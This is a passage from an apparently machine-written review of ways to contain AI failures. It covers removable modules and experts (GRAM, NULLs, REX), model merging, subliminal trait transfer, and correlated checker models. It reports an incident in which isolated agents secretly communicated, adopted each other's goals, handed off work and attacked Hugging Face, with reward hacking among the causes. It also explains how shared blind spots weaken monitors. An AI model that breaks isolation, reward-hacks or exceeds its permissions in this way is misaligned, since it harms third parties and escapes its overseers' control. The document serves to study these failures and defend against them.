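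At the largest model size, GRAM's ratio on virology, the domain it kept, jumped to a misleading 1.51, compared with 1.01 for filtering. The researchers had changed how they combined small batches into one update, which made each module learn faster, but they kept oversampling the dual-use text. They regard the jump as a side effect of that choice.

### Several modules at once

With four modules, a developer can choose among 16 combinations. The 800-million-parameter model never trained with more than one module running, so it wasn't obvious that several would work together. The published results cover six of the 16: no module, each module alone, and all four.

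Turning on all four modules instead of only the virology module lowered GRAM's ratio slightly, from 0.99 to 0.95 on virology and from 0.96 to 0.90 on general text. The same change with LoRA adapters lowered the ratio more, from 0.95 to 0.78 on virology and from 0.95 to 0.76 on general text.

A LoRA adapter changes a weight matrix $W$ by adding the product of two thin matrices, $B_iA_i$. Switching on several adapters adds up their changes:

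$$y = Wx + \sum_i B_iA_i\,x$$

Each adapter learned its change with no other adapter present. Suppose all four domains need the same shift of 0.3 in some direction, perhaps because they all use technical prose. Trained separately, each adapter learns the full 0.3. One adapter alone then gives the right shift, but all four together give a shift of 1.2. In GRAM, the core keeps training alongside the modules and can learn what the domains have in common, so the modules have less to duplicate.

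This explanation is a guess, and Roland and colleagues say they don't have a clear account of the difference. The cause may be the order of training rather than the adapters. In a test on models with 100 million parameters, they swapped the two designs, building GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and the separately trained parts as added neurons. This made little difference to what the models kept or lost, but the researchers didn't report how the swapped versions combined. Ward and colleagues had found that adapters separate behaviour less well than neurons, but they were relying on adapters to sort unlabelled data, which is harder.

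If modules interfered with each other, removing one that contains a failure would change how the remaining parts behave. A developer would then have to test every combination of modules, and each added module doubles the number of combinations.

### Half the labels missing

To see how much missing labels matter, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the data for a model with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled half as general text. GRAM ran and updated the core and all four modules on it. The ratios below are for models with every module or adapter off:

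| Method | General text | Removed domains | Removed, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Filtering did badly because the model could learn most of the dual-use knowledge from half of the dual-use text. GRAM removed far more of that knowledge than filtering did, with a small loss in general performance. Absorption is the likely reason, and it was possible because every module ran on the unlabelled text.

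GRAM's advantage over filtering shrank when the researchers used further training to try to bring the knowledge back. Its ratio was 0.25 below filtering's before this training and 0.09 below afterwards. Some of the unlabelled dual-use knowledge was therefore probably in the core, where a little training could make it usable again.

For this test, the researchers also shrank each GRAM module from about 10% of the baseline's feed-forward width to 1.25%, and found this kind of change necessary for good performance. They removed labels without regard to content, whereas a real classifier would more often miss unusual or disguised examples. Those examples may look least like the ones that trained the module, and for a failure such as deception, they could matter most.

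### A removable part for every article

GRAM requires developers to choose a few domains in advance. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) concurrently developed NULLs, a related method that gives every source its own removable part (*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*). They trained a billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a separate source.

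Each feed-forward layer has a backbone of 500 neurons that run on every input and a pool of 8,000 other neurons called sinks. Each article's title seeds a random choice of 100 sinks in each layer, which run whenever the model trains on that article. Two articles share $100 \times 100/8000 = 1.25$ sinks per layer on average, but each sink is used for about 75,000 articles.

The backbone stays trainable and learns from every article. A fact that appears in only one article gets stored in that article's sinks, because few other articles disturb them, while updates from all the others disturb the backbone. Once the sinks predict the fact, little is left for the backbone to learn about it. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the backbone.

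Ghosal and colleagues removed an article by running the model with the sinks of the most similar other article in place of its own. The model lost most facts found only in the removed article, kept those found elsewhere, and closely matched a model retrained without the article. In a second test, they removed the Harry Potter books. When trained further on part of the books, the model regained the knowledge no faster than a model that had never seen them learned it. The same training reversed a standard unlearning method within ten steps. On four general benchmarks, the model averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary transformer.

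NULLs activates sparsely and separates knowledge well, but it chooses neurons by a fixed rule based on the source, whereas an MoE model would use a learned router. This rule would probably make a disposition harder to contain. A habit of flattery occurs in many sources, and NULLs stores what many sources share in its backbone, the one part a developer can't remove.

### Knowledge that would hardly have spread anyway

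The GRAM experiments measure how well a model predicts text on a subject, and none of them involves a disposition. The ablation test goes well, and the children's stories also allow a rough version of the spread test. Switching on the deadlines module raised GRAM's ratio on deadline stories from 0.61 to 0.97 and left the average ratio on the other three removed topics almost unchanged, so $R$ is close to zero. But the ordinary dense models in the filtering comparison give nearly the same result. Adding deadline stories to their training data raised the ratio on that topic by 0.32 and on the other three by less than 0.01 on average, for an $R$ of about 0.02. For insecure code in GPT-4o, $R$ was about 0.25.

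Knowledge of this kind stays narrow without any special architecture, and GRAM adds the ability to delete it. It is a separate question whether a module could contain a lesson that tends to spread. While the module is on, a bad disposition inside it could affect every subject through the residual stream. Deleting the module would help only if the core had not learned the same disposition from the general text or from the batches that update the core.

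The models were also only pretrained. Roland and colleagues list instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, as an open problem because it could strengthen or weaken the separation. Much of an assistant's character comes from that stage, when developers reward helpfulness, honesty and refusals on every subject at once. There is no obvious label for assigning this training to a particular module.

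Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will. A developer would have to choose the domains before an expensive training run and couldn't add a module for a danger discovered later. REX, which moves knowledge into removable experts after pretraining, is meant to avoid that constraint.

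## REX: moving knowledge into removable experts after pretraining

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies REX to finished MoE models, where hazardous knowledge is already spread throughout. The method adds new experts, tries to move the knowledge into them, and then deletes those experts.

The usual alternative is unlearning, but further training easily reversed it in the SGTM and GRAM experiments. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports that even retraining on harmless data undid two such methods. Retraining can't restore deleted experts in this way, though it could still bring back any knowledge stored outside them.

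Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory tested REX on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. The first two models have 256 experts in each of 40 layers, and Gemma 4 has 128 in each of 30. All three run 8 experts per token plus a feed-forward part that is always on. The researchers removed biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge in separate runs on each model, for a total of six settings.

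### Copying, separating and deleting

REX first decides which experts to copy. It counts how often the router picks expert $i$ on hazardous text and on general text, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta_i = f_i^{\text{haz}} - f_i^{\text{gen}}$$

Suppose one expert runs on 30% of biology tokens and 28% of general tokens, and another runs on 12% and 2%. The differences are 2 and 10 percentage points, so REX ranks the second expert higher, because the first mostly does general work. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their router weights, and scales down the originals by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. Left at full strength, the originals would compete with the copies for hazardous text, but setting them to zero would badly damage the model's general ability.

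Routing frequency is a poor guide to an expert's importance, as Engmann and colleagues found, but here it only chooses a starting point for further training. That training is a form of gradient routing:

| Training text | What can run | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | original and new experts | new experts and router |
| General | original experts only | original experts and router |

Attention, the embeddings and the always-on part stay frozen. Training on general text does little to reinforce the hazardous knowledge in the original experts, so that knowledge should gradually fade.

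In four of the six settings, including Qwen3.5 on biology, the researchers set the learning rate of the new experts to zero. The new experts therefore remained copies with a little noise added, and the hazardous text changed only the router. No knowledge moved into the new experts during training, since they already contained whatever was in the experts they were copied from. Training adjusted the router to use the new experts, and it adjusted the original experts to work without that knowledge.

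Two extra penalties push the router to separate the two kinds of text. Let $\bar z$ be the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the first penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases} 6\,\max(0,\; 0.75 - \bar z) & \text{on hazardous text} \\ \max(0,\; \bar z - 0.02) & \text{on general text} \end{cases}$$

If the new experts receive 40% of the weight on biology text, the penalty is $6 \times 0.35 = 2.1$, and it disappears once they receive 75%.

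A new expert can still enter the top eight on general text with a tiny weight. The second penalty therefore compares the highest router score among the new experts, $s_{\text{new}}$, with the eighth-highest score among the originals, $s_{(8)}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \text{average of } \max\big(0,\; 0.1 - (s_{(8)} - s_{\text{new}})\big) \text{ over general tokens}$$

If $s_{(8)}$ is 1.50 and $s_{\text{new}}$ is 1.45, the gap and the penalty are both 0.05. There is no penalty when the gap is 0.1 or more. Training minimises the usual prediction error plus $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mass}}$ and 30 times $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$.

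The separation was only partial. On biology text, the new experts' share of the routing weight rose from 17–27% before training to 65–76% after. On cybersecurity text, it reached only 35–47%. The worst case was Intern-S2 after biology training, where the new experts still received 20% of the weight on general text, ten times the intended limit.

Next, REX deletes the new experts and their router weights. It then cleans up what is left with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text. If $\phi(t)$ is the vector for token $t$ at a chosen early layer, the clean-up minimises

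$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{haz}}\,\lVert \phi(t) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{gen}}\,\lVert \phi(t) - \phi_{\text{before}}(t) \rVert^2$$

where $u$ is a fixed random direction and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants. The first term pushes hazardous text towards a meaningless vector, and the second keeps general text where it was. In Qwen3.5, the clean-up changes only the experts and the always-on part in three early layers.

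To fine-tune the model later, the developer puts the new experts back, trains the complete model and deletes them again. This produces a full version for authorised users and a reduced one for the public.

### Scores before fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, without the most sensitive details. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. MMLU tests general knowledge across many subjects. The table compares the original models with the models after the deletion and clean-up:

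| Setting | Hazardous knowledge, original | Hazardous knowledge, REX | MMLU, original | MMLU, REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 32.4% | 82.4% | 77.2% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 29.6% | 85.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 33.6% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.2% | 82.4% | 80.7% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 26.3% | 85.0% | 84.1% |
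| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 29.4% | 74.3% | 71.9% |

For Qwen3.5 on biology, the hazardous score fell by 50.8 points and MMLU by 5.2. The paper's abstract gives a fall of 48.4 points and an MMLU change of less than 3 because it compares the cleaned-up model's scores with the new experts attached (80.8% on the hazardous test and 80.1% on MMLU) to its scores without them. That comparison leaves out REX's earlier damage to general knowledge, which accounts for 2.3 of the 5.2 MMLU points.

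REX lowered MMLU scores mostly in neighbouring subjects. Qwen3.5's score in biology and health fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while its score in all other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%. Removing cybersecurity knowledge lowered its computer science score by 23 points, but this had little effect on the overall MMLU score because only 3% of the questions are about computer science. Intern-S2 scored 85.8% in biology and health after the clean-up alone and 68.2% after all of REX, so copying, retraining and deletion must have caused most of the loss. *Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) suggests one possible reason. Training on the text to keep does little to protect experts that rarely run on it but often run on the text to forget, and REX selects experts of this kind.

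### What the deleted experts left behind

To find out how much each step contributes, Jin and colleagues tried the deletion and the clean-up separately. These are the scores on the hazardous test:

| Setting | Original | Deletion only | Clean-up only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 62.9% | 41.6% | 32.4% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 64.3% | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 33.6% |
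| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% | 31.8% | 28.2% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 45.1% | 30.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 48.1% | 30.9% | 29.4% |

Deleting the experts left most of the knowledge in the model. On biology, Qwen3.5 scored 58.2 points above chance before the deletion and 37.9 points above chance after it, so it kept about 65% of its margin. Intern-S2 kept 67% and Gemma 4 kept 84%. In every setting, the clean-up alone lowered the score more than the deletion alone did, even though the clean-up is the kind of unlearning that REX is meant to improve on.

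Jin and colleagues attribute the remainder partly to the original experts, which hadn't fully forgotten, and partly to components that the training never changed, such as attention and the always-on part. The embeddings were also frozen. The experiment doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge each component holds, but the deletion left the frozen ones with whatever they had before REX. This is direct evidence that removing experts doesn't remove everything a model knows about a subject, even after training designed to concentrate that knowledge in them.

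In Intern-S2, removing the eight new experts from each layer lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%. Removing eight random original experts per layer instead left the score at 78.9%, averaged over five random draws, so the effect was specific to the new experts.

Before the clean-up, attaching or removing the new experts changed Qwen3.5's score by only 18.9 points, so the 48.4-point difference in the abstract may not mean that they held nearly all of the knowledge. The clean-up may explain the larger difference. It scrambles biology text mainly through the remaining experts in three layers, which biology text largely bypasses when the new experts are attached. Attaching them could therefore restore access to knowledge stored elsewhere in the network, as well as add their own.

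A further ablation on Intern-S2 raises doubts about how much knowledge REX moved. With only the rule about which experts learn from which text, the biology score after deletion was 68.4%. Keeping the new experts off general text and adding the routing penalties lowered it to 64.3%. But the score with the new experts attached also fell, from 84.2% to 79.4%, so these additions seem to have made the whole model slightly worse at biology without moving more knowledge into the removable experts. Each version was trained only once.

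### Fine-tuning after the removal

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, from which they had removed the life-science parts. They compared REX with nine unlearning methods and set aside those that had wrecked the model. Gradient ascent, for example, lowered Qwen3.5's biology score to 25% but its MMLU score to 28%. The table shows, for each setting, the usable method with the lowest hazardous score before fine-tuning:

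| Setting | REX, before | REX, after | Best unlearning method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 32.4% | 42.8% | RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 29.6% | 55.0% | RMU | 37.4% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 33.6% | 41.3% | gradient difference | 28.6% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2% | 27.3% | RMU | 27.5% | 40.6% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3% | 29.8% | PDU | 27.8% | 40.1% |
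| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4% | 34.0% | PDU | 25.1% | 35.5% |

Gradient difference trains the model to predict hazardous text badly and general text well. PDU makes the model's predictions on hazardous text as uninformative as possible while limiting how much its predictions on general text worsen.

REX had the lowest score after fine-tuning in all six settings, though its margin on Gemma 4 in cybersecurity is small. Qwen3.5's 42.8% may overstate the knowledge left in the model. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions, so a model could score about that much by always choosing it.

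The comparison is uneven because Jin and colleagues deleted REX's experts after fine-tuning but applied the other unlearning methods before it. A developer who controls the whole process could also apply those methods after fine-tuning, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

Someone who downloads the public version and fine-tunes it can't attach the missing experts first. The researchers covered this case by fine-tuning the reduced model directly, again on data without life sciences. The biology scores were:

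| Model before fine-tuning | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with clean-up only | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| REX, without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| REX, with the new experts, deleted afterwards | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, direct fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level after deletion alone (62.9% and 64.3%). Ordinary training seems to have undone the clean-up but not the deletion. Because the fine-tuning data contained little or no biology, most of the recovered knowledge must have remained in the reduced model.

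Keeping the new experts attached during fine-tuning worked better. Jin and colleagues think the router sends related tokens to these experts, which then receive most of the relevant updates. Absorption could also explain this in a similar way. With the new experts attached, the model can already handle text that the clean-up had scrambled, so training should do less to repair the rest of the network.

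The same laboratory repeated the experiment on a fourth model in *Safin-1.5* (2026), with one set of 16 new experts per layer for both subjects. The biology score fell from 82.6% to 36.2%. It rose to 40.8% after fine-tuning with the new experts attached, and to 64.0% after fine-tuning without them. A later round of safety training with the experts attached left it at 43.7%. The researchers warn that training without the new experts could push hazardous content from safety data into shared parameters.

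Neither study tested an attacker who fine-tunes the reduced model on biology text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran that harder test on 6.9-billion-parameter models they had trained from scratch on filtered data. Those models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. REX reached 63% in Qwen3.5 after less fine-tuning on unrelated data, so it is probably a weaker safeguard than leaving the knowledge out of pretraining.

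### Repairing a failure found late

REX takes much less training than repeating pretraining. For Qwen3.5, separating the biology knowledge took 273 million tokens, and separating the cybersecurity knowledge took about 12 million.

But Jin and colleagues knew what they wanted to remove, and Li and colleagues had already compiled the hazardous texts and a test on the same subjects. A developer who notices that a model sometimes deceives users has no such texts or test, and may not know which situations trigger the deception. If it came from a recent round of fine-tuning, returning to an earlier copy of the model would be simpler and more thorough than using REX.

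REX is also poorly suited to dispositions such as flattery. It relies on the original experts forgetting what general text doesn't require, but training on conversations about any subject could preserve the habit. The router would also have trouble recognising the relevant tokens. If the habit depends on attention heads, as misalignment partly did in Haseeb and Tahir's three fine-tuned models, REX would leave those heads unchanged.

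## Failures that cross between separate models

REX and GRAM divide a single network, so their removable parts still share attention and a residual stream with the rest of the network. Separate models share neither. If one model answers medical questions, another writes code, and they exchange only text, training the coding model can't change the medical model's weights.

### Many services instead of one agent

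Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed building advanced AI from separate systems and called the result Comprehensive AI Services. Earlier writing on superintelligence had mostly imagined a single mind that pursues its own goals. Drexler instead started from AI systems as products of research and development that perform tasks. A service delivers a bounded result for one task, using bounded resources and time. A program that returns a translation and stops is a service, but an agent told to earn as much money as it can, indefinitely, is not. Drexler argued that enough services could together do what a general agent would do, including developing new services.

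Using a separate model for each service can help contain failures because a fault in a translation model, for example, directly affects only translations. Developers can also test each model on its narrow task and replace it without retraining the others.

A later proposal adds ideas from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of industrial disasters. Perrow expected accidents in systems whose parts interact in ways operators can't follow, especially if a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. The proposal is to keep small specialised AI parts, assemble the ones a task needs, and take them apart or reset them afterwards. A system that exists only briefly has little time to carry out a long plan, and people can check its work at the gaps between parts.

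Both schemes have drawbacks. Services don't offer the open-ended agent, needing little supervision, that some customers want. Frequent resets lose useful context, and resetting weights means paying for retraining. More fundamentally, Drexler's argument works best if the services come from separate development efforts. Developers now adapt a few large general models to many jobs, so two services with different tasks may have nearly the same weights.

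### Merging separately trained models

Running many models is expensive, so developers sometimes merge them into one. If several models started from the same base weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tuning gave model $i$ the weights $\theta_i$, the simplest merge adds up their changes:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

The numbers $\lambda_i$ set how much each model contributes. Merging removes the separation between the models, and their changes can interfere with each other, as summed LoRA adapters did in the GRAM experiments.

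In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that they pass on misalignment along with expertise. They addressed this by adding safety examples to the data that some methods use to choose the $\lambda_i$, so that the merge preserves safe behaviour as one more skill.

The formula suggests that averaging should dilute a fault found in only one model but preserve one that all the models share. If a developer averages five models, each $\lambda_i$ is 0.2. If fine-tuning moved one model by 1 unit in a harmful direction and didn't move the other four, the merged model moves by 0.2. If fine-tuning moved all five by 1 unit, the merged model also moves by 1. Networks aren't linear, so a diluted fault could still affect behaviour, but later results roughly follow this pattern.

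*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each with its base model, in varying proportions. As the base model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic writing got worse until they settled near the base models' level. Scores on the WMDP test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, and Qwen's stayed between 60% and 62%. The hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining, which both models in a merge share, while the avoidance of toxic language comes largely from later training that only the instruction-trained model received.

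Merging can also spread good behaviour. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) made Llama 3 models for medicine and finance considerably safer by adding the weight changes from safety training, with little or no loss of expertise. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning recovers some of the safety lost during fine-tuning.

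Despite these successes, merging is not safe in general. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the arithmetic that adds safe behaviour can also remove it, and that strong corrections often damage fluency while weak ones leave the problem in place. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes a small but important set of harmful and borderline prompts on which plain merging does worse than the safest of the original models. Constraining the merge to stay close to that model helped.

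*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that merging a model with its own base can't make it less safe than the base, which anyone can already download. That reasoning doesn't extend to merging two different fine-tuned models. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that models that are safe individually can produce an unsafe model when merged.

### A preference carried by numbers

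A developer who never merges weights may still train one model on another's output. In 2025, Alex Cloud (first author on *Gradient Routing*) and a different group of colleagues found that this can transmit traits the output doesn't mention. They called the effect subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

In the main experiment, the researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same model, trains on the remaining answers without seeing the instruction. The student then tends to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal. Teachers with broader misalignment also pass it on to their students through numbers, code and written reasoning.

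Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, give figures for a teacher that loves cats. After training on 25,800 of its number sequences, a student that could change all its weights named the cat 3% of the time. A student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, of rank 1, named it 87% of the time. (The rank is the number of independent directions in which an adapter can change each weight matrix.)

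Cloud and his colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. For a given input, this changes the teacher's output by about $J\delta$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. If the student takes one training step towards the teacher's output, with squared error and learning rate $\eta$, its weights move by

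$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about, and it points partly towards that change whenever the change affects the output.

A toy network has two weights, $p$ and $q$. Its number output is $p + q$ and its liking for cats is $p$. The teacher and student both start with both weights at 0, and training raises the teacher's $p$ to 1. The student then trains only on the teacher's number output, which is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises both of the student's weights, and therefore its liking for cats, to 0.1. By the end of training, both weights are 0.5 and the student has half of the teacher's liking for cats. In a network with a different start, the two outputs may depend on the weights in another way.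 If the student's liking for cats were $p - q$, the same training would leave that liking at 0.

The theorem guarantees less than the experiments show. As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, it covers only the student's first training step and applies only near the common starting point. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a related result, also for a single step, for a network that computes two sets of outputs from the same hidden layers. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, so it doesn't cover a teacher that is only instructed to love owls, which leaves its weights unchanged.

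*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for that case. In Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, the instruction had nearly the same effect as adding one fixed direction to the teacher's residual stream. Training on the numbers gave the student a similar direction. Removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers almost completely prevented the trait from transferring. Undoing the student's shift along its own direction removed more than half of the trait. This resembles the persona account of emergent misalignment.

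### How fragile the effect is

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on context. One student learned a preference for wolves in training that used Qwen's standard system prompt. It then mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals when that prompt was present, up from 8.9% before training, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was absent.

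Feng and colleagues corrected the first of these findings. Smaller adapters need higher learning rates, and once they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as rank rose from 1 to 256. Training all the weights could also transmit the preference, but it took far more data. In large adapters that had barely picked up the preference, adding penalties that keep the weights close to their starting values strengthened the transfer.

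That last result complicates containment, since limiting how much training can change a model is a natural way to keep what it learns narrow. The BLOCK-EM penalty reduced emergent misalignment for a time, but it targeted features researchers already knew were harmful. Feng and colleagues suspect that general restrictions favour simple solutions, and that "behave like a model that loves cats" is a simpler way to reproduce the numbers than learning their patterns one by one.

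### Teachers and students with different starting weights

Cloud and his colleagues found no transfer through numbers between models with different starting weights, which suggested an easy safeguard of never training a model on the output of another that shares its starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the limit by the internal structures that link a trait to odd patterns in numbers, since only models that start out alike would have the same links. Consistent with this, Blank and colleagues found that a model's own directions made its numbers easier to predict, whereas directions from the model OLMo made the numbers of a similarly instructed Qwen model harder to predict.

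The safeguard turns out to be imperfect. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students from small open models on number sequences. They compared each student with control students, which had trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference, and counted the students that favoured the animal more than every control did:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (percentage points) |
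|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

All six rates are well above chance. The last column includes only students that beat the controls, so typical transfer between different models is even weaker than its figures. A few pairs did transfer strongly, and one student with different starting weights and data order rose by 61 points. But many of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

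Transfer was more consistent when the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, with the preference passing between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This method exposes the preference more directly, because the probabilities include those of animal names. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, leaving animal names out of the comparison removed almost all of the transfer from a 160-million-parameter model to a larger one.

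Different starting weights therefore reduce the risk a good deal but do not remove it. Most of these experiments used very small models and harmless preferences. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studied actual misalignment in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned an aligned model on bad answers to one kind of request, then used it as a teacher to train a copy of the original aligned model on benign prompts.

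The student became misaligned even when it wrote all the training answers itself and the teacher only rated how likely each token was. Misalignment transferred more strongly this way than when the student imitated the teacher's text. The choice of prompts affected how much misalignment the student picked up, but the teacher determined which kinds of request triggered it. Askin and colleagues conclude that a developer has to check the teacher as well as the data.

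In a system of separate services, a narrow interface, even one that carries only three-digit numbers, therefore isn't enough to stop the trait from spreading if one service trains on what comes through it. A service that only reads the numbers, without training on them, doesn't acquire the trait this way.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

In July 2026, a failure spread between running models through messages. OpenAI had given a very difficult cybersecurity test to tens of thousands of agents, which are models that can use software and work through many steps by themselves. Each was supposed to work alone. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models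 and datasets.

The agents shared work and goals as well as information. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created the board was running out of computing budget and handed its work to a successor that had more. The successor assigned jobs to other agents, and the group developed its own rules for managing them. OpenAI traced the incident to four patterns of misalignment, which Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI* lists as reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and "agents adopting goals from one another".

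The last pattern is the most relevant to containment. An agent can take up a goal from a message without any change to its weights, so the goal can spread much faster than something learned through training. The handover also shows a weakness in the plan to reset AI systems often. A reset clears an agent's context, but it does little if the agent has already left its work where a successor can find it.

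The incident is weaker evidence about copies of a single model. Redwood Research, which investigated it with METR, notes that the agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. About 500 of the agents on the board didn't join the attack, and at least one judged the activity malicious and declined to take part.

The published account also has limits. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says it brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and METR and Redwood to assess the agents' behaviour. But it asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

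OpenAI had intended these agents to be isolated, so the incident was a failure of isolation, not a test of Drexler's design. In July, the existence of any messages between the agents was already a warning sign. Services in Drexler's design would routinely exchange work, so investigators would have to pick out a harmful goal among thousands of legitimate messages.

### Copies that fail together

A developer might have several models check each other's work, so that a failure has to get past all of them. This helps much less if the models are copies, because they have the same weights and an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several safeguards at once.

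Suppose a checker misses 10% of dangerous actions. If three checkers failed independently, all three would miss the same action with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$, or one time in a thousand. Now suppose that the three are copies, and that 8% of dangerous actions fall in a blind spot that comes from their weights. Every copy misses those. On the remaining 92%, each copy makes occasional random mistakes, with probability $q$. For the total to stay at 10%, $q$ has to be $0.02/0.92 \approx 0.022$. The probability that all $n$ copies miss an action is

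$$P = 0.08 + 0.92\,q^{\,n}$$

For three copies, this is about 0.08, 80 times the figure for independent checkers. A hundred copies would do no better, because $P$ can't fall below 0.08. A single copy paired with a different model that also misses 10% of the actions, but independently, would miss only $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$ of them, so in this example adding one unrelated checker helps more than adding any number of copies.

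The size of the blind spot is invented, and real copies vary somewhat because they receive different prompts and choose their words partly at random. Fully independent models are also hard to find, since two copies fine-tuned for different jobs are still related. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested ten merged models, each built from two of five task-specific models. Almost none complied with plainly harmful requests, so the merged models had kept their safety training, but they had also inherited weaknesses from their pretrained base model. A normal safety test would have missed those weaknesses.

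Subliminal learning could make a checker miss more of the failures in the model it monitors. If the checker starts from the same weights as that model and then trains on its output, it may pick up the tendency it is supposed to catch, even after a filter has removed every visible sign of that tendency from the data.

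## Experiments that would test containment

Existing comparisons of dense and sparse models don't separate the effect of architecture from the effects of size, developer and training, and most tests of removable modules concern knowledge rather than dispositions. Five experiments could fill these gaps. All involve low rates of misbehaviour, so the number of answers and training runs matters as much as the design.

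### How many answers and how many runs

Suppose a sparse model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time and its dense counterpart 2% of the time. To tell two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, an experimenter needs about

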